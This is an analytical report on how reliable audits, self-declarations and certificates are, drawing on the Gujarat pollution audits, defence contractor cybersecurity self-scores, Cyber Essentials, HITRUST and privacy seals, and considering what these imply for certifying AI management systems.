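Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory outside audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked strong. Each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. If it filed inaccurate reports, it could lose its licence and have its reports on other plants declared void.

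The prices should have worried people, because they were too low for many auditors to have taken all the measurements. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants claimed that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution control board to change the audit system for 233 plants, chosen at random from the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 stayed under the old rules. In 2009 and 2010, each of the 233 plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically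 within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges made the same surprise visits, known as back-checks, to a sample of the plants under the old system. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

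Some plants may have run their filters harder on audit day, since auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers did not. But this can't be the main reason the auditors' readings were lower. It would not produce so many readings just under the limit, and it would also have affected plants in the treatment group, where false reports of compliance were about 80% less common.

The study's averages allow a rough comparison with the invented pass rates above. Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings met the standard, but auditors reported about 85% as meeting it. Even if auditors passed every compliant reading, they must also have passed about 65% of the non-compliant ones. Under the reform, the equivalent figure was about 14%. A reading reported as compliant therefore had at most a 66% chance of being so under the old system and a 92% chance under the reform. The true chances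 could be lower because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the treatment group than at one in the control group. The difference therefore seems to come more from the incentives than from better auditors being drawn to the better-paid work.

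Treatment plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found their average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

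The share of readings that met the legal standard hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest audit of an AI company may have less effect if only the company's own staff read it.

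The researchers tested the reform as a package, so nobody knows which part had the largest effect. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could evade the flat fee by paying the auditor on the side.

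### Reputation in the same market

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines whether the market rewarded honest auditors in Gujarat by comparing 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. The best firms were about right on average, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. A fairly accurate firm (the 75th percentile) charged about 12% more than a fairly inaccurate one (the 25th), although with only 17 firms this difference could easily be chance. Plants that used the more accurate firm also received 22% fewer costly penalties, and this result is firmer.

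The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. This is the signaling that Spence's model describes, so the certifiers' reply is partly right. A few honest firms found a niche, but most audits remained unreliable. The niche also depended on the regulator knowing which auditors to trust, as its head said it did. A hospital comparing certificates from two accredited certifiers would struggle to tell which certifier to trust.

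### How much of the reform AI certification has

| Part of the reform | Gujarat | Accredited AI certification |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The client chooses the certifier and may object to individual auditors |
| Payment | A flat fee from a central pool | The client pays; the rules set a starting figure for audit days but not the price |
| Checks on the auditor | Colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced | The accreditation body reads files and watches a few audits, with the auditors' knowledge |
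| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | No equivalent |

The rules on audit time partly substitute for the flat fee, because they make it harder for auditors to win clients by skipping work. Watching an audit is a weaker check than repeating it, because only repeating the audit compares what the auditors reported with what was there.

Back-checks would be harder to run for AI because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves a good deal to judgement, whereas two people can measure emissions from the same chimney. A second team could still look at the same evidence. If the auditors sampled three of Pellworth's eleven software changes and found the impact assessments in order, another team could ask for the same three a fortnight later. Frequent disagreement between teams would be worth knowing about, even if it wasn't clear which was right.

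Gujarat's error rates can't be assumed to hold for AI certifiers. Many of the Indian auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the work, whereas large international certifiers have a brand and many other clients to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with a few big firms, but they add that American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight, even in such markets. The experiment is good evidence that having clients pay their auditors can corrupt audits despite strict rules on paper, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens in AI.

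Even Gujarat adopted only part of its own reform. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board began assigning auditors at random for a set fee in January 2015. By 2019 the board still had not introduced on-site re-checks, which are meant to stop side payments. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. They also let companies commission audits themselves, but don't specify how this fits with random assignment. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

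Proposals for AI audits tend to start with the auditor's ties to the client other than the audit fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. These measures are sensible, but in Gujarat the audit fee was a large part of the problem. Certification at least specifies an external auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and that over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be.

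### What else changes an auditor's findings

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands often pay for audits of their suppliers, which makes it possible to compare buyer-paid audits with factory-paid ones. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for breaches of labour codes, such as child labour, unpaid wages or locked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

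| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |

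An 8% difference looks small compared with the results from Gujarat. One likely reason is that factories in this study rarely controlled the process, even when they paid. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A company seeking an AI certificate pays for the audit and controls the process, so it probably has more influence over the auditors than these factories had.

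Familiarity matters for AI certification because surveillance audits bring a certifier back to the same client every year. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors check the same things as last time, or come to see things as the managers do. A certifier could send new people at little cost, although some managers of auditing firms told the researchers they liked to send the same auditors back because the audit went faster. Later audits also found fewer violations, regardless of who carried them out. A factory's fourth audit recorded nearly three fewer than its first, which may well mean that factories had fixed some problems.

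More experienced teams recorded more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before. Surprise visits made no clear difference. The study cannot show which audits were right, since nobody went back to count the true number of violations. A team that records more might be fussier rather than more accurate, though under-reporting seems the greater danger in most factories. The payment result fits earlier studies, cited by Short and colleagues, in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services.

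Training is the easiest of these factors for a certifier to change. Teams recorded about one more violation per audit when their best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses rather than two. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a doctored payroll. A master's degree made no detectable difference. If the same holds for AI, a certifier would gain more from teaching its auditors to recognise a test set that is too small than from hiring people with more degrees. The 24 hours of training that ISO/IEC 42006 requires would also seem a low minimum.

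## Self-declared conformity checked by outsiders

The outside auditors who reported on the Gujarat factories were often wrong. A self-declaration involves no auditor, so a buyer depends on the company to assess itself competently and report the result honestly. Finding out how well companies do this requires assessing them again after they have made their claims. Some of the best-documented examples are American defence contractors, which score their own information security and whose scores the government can check.

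### How contractors score themselves

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many of these companies hold sensitive but unclassified information, and those that do must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a security standard.

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) explains how to score a company against those requirements. The company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet.

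| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Letting only authorised users into the system |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is missing | 2 | Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypting sensitive information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Not reusing a user's identifier for a set period |
| No score possible | 1 | Having a system security plan |

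A company that had written a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company would lose three points if it used multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote users but not for everyone else, and another three if its encryption lacked the required government validation. With only those two faults, it would score 104.

The rules are strict about unfinished work. A company that has rolled out multi-factor authentication to three quarters of the intended users still loses points, even if it has a plan for the rest. But the rules leave some room for judgement, because a company can count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" that it is dealing with. The methodology sets no limit on how long "temporary" may last, so a lenient scorer could put many problems in that category.

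The department assigns a confidence level of "Low" to any score a company generates itself. The level rises to "Medium" if trained government staff review the security plan, and to "High" if they also examine evidence such as recent scan results or watch the company demonstrate its controls.

### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a contractor for the US Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its score was actually −142. The company admitted both facts when it settled a False Claims Act case for $4.6 million in March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The case is therefore firmer evidence than the settlement with Illumina, which did not admit liability.

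MORSECORP had lost six points according to the first score and 252 according to the second. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the consultant found only 22% of the controls implemented. That is about 24 of the 110, so roughly 86 were missing, with an average deduction of three points each. The average for the whole standard is about the same, so the missing controls can't have been mainly minor ones.

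The two scores are 18 months apart, and nobody has published what an outsider would have found in January 2021. The company's security may have worsened in between, but it seems unlikely to have dismantled enough of it to account for a gap of 246 points. The consultant may also have been stricter about half-finished work, though that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap either. The first assessment may also not have been careful. A contractor is supposed to score itself by reviewing its system security plan, but MORSECORP had no consolidated plan for each of its systems until 21 January 2021. According to Alston & Bird, it submitted its score the same day.

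MORSECORP hired the consultant itself, but left the 104 in the government's database for another eleven months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. So a company can get an accurate assessment without a certifier, but it may not report the result. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment gave a lower one.

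The case began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* points out that the settlement does not indicate a breach, so a buyer would not have discovered the problem from a security incident.

MORSECORP submitted a false score even though it could be sued for doing so. This weakens the idea that legal risk keeps self-declarations honest, though one case can't show by how much. Contractors that scored themselves honestly because they feared a lawsuit don't appear in settlements. Prosecutors also choose cases where something has gone badly wrong, so the 246-point gap is almost no evidence about the average contractor.

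### What reviews of other contractors found

For a less selective picture, the government would have to check contractors that nobody had accused of anything, and it has done some of this. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the official text of a rule on outside certification, the Department of Defense relied on contractors' own representations and verified them "in some instances".

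The department's Inspector General audited contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Many lacked important controls, and the department had often failed to check, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. In 2022 the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the NIST standards, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

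All ten contractors failed, which is informative even though the sample is small. If the Inspector General had picked them at random, ten failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring unless at least 74% of such contractors were in violation. However, a company violates the standard if it misses a single requirement, so some of the ten could have met nearly every requirement. The finding suggests that full conformity was rare among contractors that had agreed to it in their contracts, but it doesn't show how far each company fell short or how much any of them had exaggerated.

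The government may already hold better evidence. In each "High" assessment, the contractor submits its own score, and government assessors then score the same company on the same scale soon afterward. The average difference between the two scores would be a direct estimate of how much contractors overstate their own scores. It would probably be too low for contractors in general, because a company that expects inspectors has a reason to score itself more carefully.

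### Contractors that give themselves low scores

Not every self-assessment is inflated. Merrill Research surveys contractors every year about the score they have reported to the government. The average was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A contractor that reports −25 is admitting that it does not meet requirements in its contract. Many companies must have admitted this for the average to be so low, though their scores may not have been exact.

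Asking for a score probably encourages honesty. A company with 100 of the 110 requirements in place can report that as a score, but if it can only declare conformity, it has to overstate its position or keep quiet. A buyer might get a more honest answer from Pellworth by asking it to mark each of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 as "in place", "partly in place" or "absent" than by asking whether it conforms.

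The averages then rose to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

One explanation is that scores became inflated as more contracts came to depend on them. Another is that contractors improved because they expected outside assessors, and in doing so learned how strict the requirements are. In that case, lower confidence would be a sign of better judgement, and the 94% in 2024 would look too optimistic. Each explanation may be true of some companies. A survey of contractors' own answers can't separate them, since nobody re-assessed the respondents.

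In the survey's one figure that involves an outside check, 63% of contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. Companies presumably don't pay for assessments they expect to fail, so most of these contractors were right to think they were ready, and a large minority may have been wrong. They were probably among the better-prepared contractors, because they were assessed early and 97% of them had hired outside help. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells that kind of help, so it benefits if contractors believe they can't trust their own scores and need an adviser to pass.

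### From self-scores to certificates

The department had doubts about self-assessment, so it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. CMMC added checks that contractors met their existing requirements, along with some extra requirements for the most sensitive work. It has three levels, and a contractor's level depends on the information the contractor handles.

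| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | A government assessment centre, every three years |

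At levels 2 and 3 the contractor must also affirm every year that it still meets the requirements. Even a certified contractor therefore relies on self-declaration for most of the three-year cycle, whereas a company with an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a surveillance audit each year.

CSIS describes a Level 2 review in which assessors interview employees, examine technical records and test selected security measures. The contractor pays these private firms, as in ISO certification, but the government is more closely involved in checking them. A private accreditation body, The Cyber AB, works under contract to the department, and the government's assessment centre examines the security of each prospective assessor's own systems. Even so, a department audit found weaknesses in how assessors gained their authorisation, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification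 vetting heightening compliance risks*.

Cost was the main complaint, particularly from small firms, which make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers. The department estimated that a first outside assessment at level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Only about $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and most of the rest would pay for preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000, but that figure includes security that the contractors should have had since 2017. CSIS rightly objects that some critics blame certification for the cost of meeting the standard. A contractor that had accurately scored itself 110 would pay only for the assessment, so one that expects to pay the full cost of compliance is more or less conceding that it doesn't yet meet the standard.

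The programme also had few assessors, with 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025. GAO reported in March 2026 that the department had not documented what it would do if these proved too few. Officials told GAO they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verifying contractors' claims.

### The suspension of outside assessment

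Self-assessment under CMMC became a contract condition from 10 November 2025. The second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended that phase and announced a 60-day review. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy. Officials had to remove requirements for outside and government certification from current solicitations and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the NIST standard and score themselves, and the government will assess a selection of them.

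The department therefore returned to a system that its own auditors had criticised, without announcing that self-scores had become more accurate. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, justified the return in September by arguing that an assessment only captures a single point in time and that "Compliance doesn't equal security", as reported by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Both points are fair, but they apply to self-assessments too. The department also asked industry which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk, which it should arguably have known before requiring all of them.

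More than 1,100 responses arrived, and Davies reported that over half favoured the pause. Their objections are less clear. Federal News Network examined internal summaries of 997 responses, and *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security firm Hive Systems, recounts the findings. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some also mentioned assessors' fees. Ending outside assessment would do little to address most of these complaints.

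In October a task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says the options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart of the second phase. By the end of October the department had not approved any of them or set a new date.

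Selective government checks could still be useful, as long as contractors can't predict who will be chosen. A buyer could use the same method on a small scale. Suppose Pellworth claims to have all 38 controls in place but really has 28. If the hospital group picks five controls at random and asks for the evidence behind each, it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the ten false claims. The check would take perhaps a day, and Pellworth would have to prepare evidence for all 38 controls because it wouldn't know which five to expect. If only two claims were false, the chance of finding one would fall to about 25%.

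### AI companies' promises to the White House

AI companies have also made public promises about safety, but outsiders have had much less access to check them. In 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies against a rubric, using public information about what they had done.

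OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, belonged to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership may reflect a stronger interest in safety, or these companies may have more staff who write about it.

A low score does not show that a company broke its promises. If Apple tested a model thoroughly but published nothing, a researcher relying on public information could not give it credit. Such scores therefore tend to understate what secretive companies do. They can also overrate companies that publish a lot, because much of the public information about AI companies comes from the companies themselves. A blog post describing a safety test is some evidence that the test took place, but weaker evidence that the test was good.

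The commitments were harder to score because the study found their wording often vague, leaving doubt about what a commitment meant and what a company had to do to satisfy it. Anyone scoring a vague commitment has to decide what counts as keeping it, and another team could reasonably write a different rubric and get different percentages. The defence department's methodology, by contrast, specifies that multi-factor authentication for 75% of the intended users counts as "not implemented". Assessors who disagree about a contractor's score can at least go through it line by line. ISO/IEC 42001 falls somewhere between the two, because companies set their own risk criteria.

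The study's main criticism is that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. More than two years on, it was still highly uncertain what many companies had done. A separate set of 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of the study's recommendations. The 2026 agreement between six companies and the White House goes further by including outside auditors. If those auditors see internal test records and publish what they find, it will be possible to compare a developer's claims with its practice, as the consultant did for MORSECORP. If they report only to the companies that hire them, the public will have the same kind of evidence as in 2025.

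## Security outcomes at certified and uncertified organisations

A company can describe its controls accurately and still have a break-in, because they may be the wrong controls. Testing whether a certificate predicts safety requires comparing later outcomes at certified organisations with those at similar uncertified ones. AI management certificates are too new and too few for this comparison. Information security is the obvious place to look instead, because it has had certificates for decades and its failures can be at least partly counted.

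### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest model for AI certification. Like AI management standards, it applies to a management system and lets the organisation choose its own controls. Nearly 100,000 certificates are valid worldwide, so researchers should have many certified organisations to study.

Hardly anyone seems to have studied whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches. Researchers have mostly asked why companies adopt the standard, how it affects their profits and how share prices react when they announce a certificate. A rise in the share price suggests that investors expect the certificate to bring in money, perhaps by winning contracts, but it is little evidence that the company has become harder to hack.

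Parties with a stake in certification have filled the gap with weaker evidence. For example, PECB, which trains and certifies people in ISO 27001, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. By PECB's figures, only about 24,000 companies in the world held a certificate in 2014. If 5% of the companies big enough to have a record-breaking breach were certified, and certification had no effect on breaches, a list of the 20 largest breaches would still have a 36% chance of containing no certified company.

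There is almost no evidence on security outcomes for the standard that most resembles ISO/IEC 42001, though there is more for schemes that work rather differently.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a minimum level of protection against common attacks from the internet. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration (for example, changing default passwords), control over who has access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. Organisations cannot omit a control they consider unnecessary, as they can under ISO/IEC 27001. Some government contracts and some large companies require the certificate.

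Cyber Essentials has two levels. The basic certificate is a verified self-assessment. The organisation answers a questionnaire about its systems, a senior person confirms the answers, and an outside assessor marks them without inspecting the computers. The second level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds "an independent technical audit to verify the controls", according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If Quorley, Pellworth's invented rival, writes that it installs critical updates within 14 days, a basic assessor may have to accept the claim. A Plus assessor would scan some of its laptops and might find one with overdue updates.

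*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a government-sponsored study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, is the best-known test of the controls. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. They studied four small firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel. They reviewed each firm's network and settings and interviewed its staff to work out which vulnerabilities applied to it. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would have dealt with each one.

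Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would have fully mitigated 95 of these (69%), partly mitigated 40 (29%) and left two unmitigated. Security updates were the most useful control. Nearly all the partly mitigated vulnerabilities depended on a supplier releasing a fix, which the firm could then install.

This is good evidence that the controls address the right weaknesses, but it comes from an on-paper assessment of four firms, with no attacks on them and no comparison between certified and uncertified firms. The researchers also assumed that firms used the controls almost perfectly, and noted that a certified firm might not. They did not study phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee, or attacks by insiders.

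Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) analysed 45 real breaches in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*. A security company had given them reports on 50, but five lacked enough detail to use. Many of the 45 began with phishing. For each breach, they drew a tree of the events that led to it and marked where a control could have interrupted the attack. In one ransomware case, the intruders got in through either a malicious email or an unpatched flaw, then created accounts, switched off the antivirus software and moved on to other machines.

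The five controls could have stopped most of the 45 attacks at an early stage. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often needed measures that the scheme does not require, such as backups, staff training and monitoring. This finding probably overstates the controls' effect a little, because it is easier to see where a firewall rule would have helped once the attacker's route is known. Like Such and colleagues, Badva and colleagues tested what the controls could do and did not measure how certified organisations fared.

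The UK government's October 2024 impact evaluation surveyed organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never had one. However, it relied on earlier work by Such and colleagues to assess the effectiveness of the controls, and reported that they had mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure seems to include vulnerabilities that were only partly mitigated, and readers could easily misread it as meaning that certification prevents 99% of attacks.

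Some of the survey's results are opinions. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), 69% of respondents thought that certification had made them more competitive, and 80% agreed that it can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These opinions are useful, but respondents are not the best judges of which attacks certification prevented, because they had paid for it.

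### The 92% insurance figure

The strongest claim for Cyber Essentials comes from an October 2024 speech by the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. She said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without, and took this as proof that the scheme works. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* attribute the lower rate to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", which could be a different group, since an organisation can have the controls without the certificate.

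Neither wording identifies the insurers, the number of policies or the organisations compared. The identity of the organisations matters most, because those with a certificate are a small group that could differ from the rest in many ways, including size, industry and how much their managers worry about security. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

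If 100 uncertified organisations make ten claims, a 92% reduction means that 100 certified ones make fewer than one. For selection to explain the entire gap, certified organisations would have to be about 12 times less likely to claim for reasons unrelated to the scheme. If the controls prevent half of all claims, other differences need only account for a factor of about six, or about four if the controls prevent two thirds.

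A factor of four is plausible because organisations get insurance in different ways. CyberSmart notes that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. The certified group may therefore include many tiny firms that never sought cover and might not think to claim on it, while companies that buy their own policies probably expect to need them.

The figure also changed quickly. The 2024 evaluation cited an NCSC review from the year before that put the reduction at 80%. A change from 80% to 92% means that the claims rate of certified organisations, relative to the others, fell by more than half. The controls had barely changed, so a different set of policies or a small number of claims is a more likely explanation.

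Certified organisations probably make fewer claims, and some of the difference is probably due to the controls, given what they can do in theory. But a 92% reduction is not a reliable figure for planning. To get a firmer estimate, the government could offer free certification to 1,000 randomly chosen small firms and compare their claims with those of 1,000 others it did not invite.

Selection doesn't matter for some purposes. An insurer, for example, can use certificates to predict which customers will cost it less, whatever the reason for the difference. But a government deciding whether to make the scheme compulsory needs to know what effect certification itself has, because forcing Quorley to get a certificate won't make it resemble the firms that volunteered.

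Certified organisations can still be breached. *Mind the security gap*, a study of the scheme, starts from high-profile attacks on organisations that were certified at the time and examines whether the attacks succeeded because of the controls, the requirements or the scope of the certificates.

### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST is an American company that writes its own security requirements, authorises outside firms to assess clients against them, reviews every assessment and issues the certificates. About a quarter of its certificates are in healthcare. Unlike most certifiers, it publishes how often its clients report breaches. According to HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026), the rate was 0.64% in 2022 and 2023, 0.59% in 2024 and 0.38% in 2025.

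The company contrasts these rates with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had suffered a breach. Taken at face value, certification would be associated with a roughly hundredfold reduction in breach rates, which is large enough to cast doubt on the comparison. The table shows what each figure counts.

| Rate | Who it covers | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Environments certified by HITRUST | A reported security breach inside the certified environment | 2025 |
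| 43% | British businesses in a government survey | A breach or an attack | The previous 12 months |
| 40% | Companies with revenue above $1 billion, surveyed by KPMG | A cyberattack that led to a breach | "Recent" |
| 43% | American companies, surveyed by Talker Research | A data breach | Not limited to one year |
| 47% | Companies interviewed by Munich Re | Being affected by a cybersecurity breach | Not limited to one year |

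The main problem is that the denominator in the first row is certified environments, while the surveys cover whole companies. An "environment" is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be one product or platform. If a hospital group certifies only its patient portal and attackers then breach its payroll system, the portal still counts as free of breaches. HITRUST (2025) obscured this difference by describing the 2024 figure as the incident rate of "organizations".

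The surveys also use broader definitions. In the British survey, an "attack" can include a phishing email that deceived nobody. A billion-dollar company also has far more systems that attackers can target than a single certified platform does.

HITRUST's contracts require clients to report breaches, and it also monitors public sources. For its most demanding certificate, r2, the assessor must ask about breaches after a year. Assessors don't have to ask clients with either of the two less demanding certificates, so the breach count for those clients depends more on their honesty and on news coverage. Clients also can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

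The fall in the breach rate from 0.59% in 2024 to 0.38% in 2025 may mean little. If there were 2,000 certified environments, a number chosen only for illustration, breaches would have fallen from about 12 to about 8.

A fairer comparison would use healthcare breaches that organisations must report by law. The US government's public list shows 710 for 2025, each affecting at least 500 people. HITRUST checked the 50 largest and found that none had happened in a certified environment. This is encouraging, but if only 2% of the environments where such a breach could happen were certified, there would be a 36% chance of finding none among 50, even if certification had no effect. The 0.38% breach rate may also be less remarkable than it looks. If 200,000 organisations had to report to the list, 710 breaches would be a rate of 0.36%, though many of those organisations would be small practices with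 fewer records to steal.

Some features of the HITRUST scheme make a real benefit plausible. The requirements are specific, such as reviewing every user account at least once a year and locking accounts after repeated failed logins. HITRUST checks them against a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also reviews every assessment, whereas an accreditation body only samples a certifier's work. In 2025, HITRUST returned 14% of assessments for correction at the first check. But it earns money from certificates, and its breach rates can't show how much safer its clients are.

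### Privacy seals and adverse selection

The surveys and claims data are both limited because they depend on someone noticing and reporting a failure. Websites are easier to study because a researcher can test thousands of them in the same way, whether or not they have a certificate.

From the late 1990s, companies could pay for a privacy seal to display on their websites. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal, and its main competitor was BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular sites with and without the seals, about half a million in all. The data on the sites' behaviour came from a firm called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a different email address to measure how much junk mail followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer, which it then scanned for spyware.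 Edelman discloses in the paper that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Popularity, type of site and complexity did not explain the gap. Sites with forms or downloads have more ways to fail a test than plain pages do, but when Edelman looked only at those sites, the ones with the seal still did worse.

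The percentages make the BBBOnLine result look much stronger than it is. Three of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without the seal, and a difference of four sites could easily be chance.

The tests did not measure what TRUSTe had promised. Its seal covered privacy policies and complaints, and did not limit how much email a site could send. One site with the seal, together with its partners, sent 485 messages to a single address in a week, and its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. TRUSTe could fairly say that such a site had met its requirements. But visitors took the seal as a sign that a site behaved well in general, which is why sites paid for it. A hospital would be making the same mistake if it took Pellworth's AI management certificate as a sign that its software is accurate.

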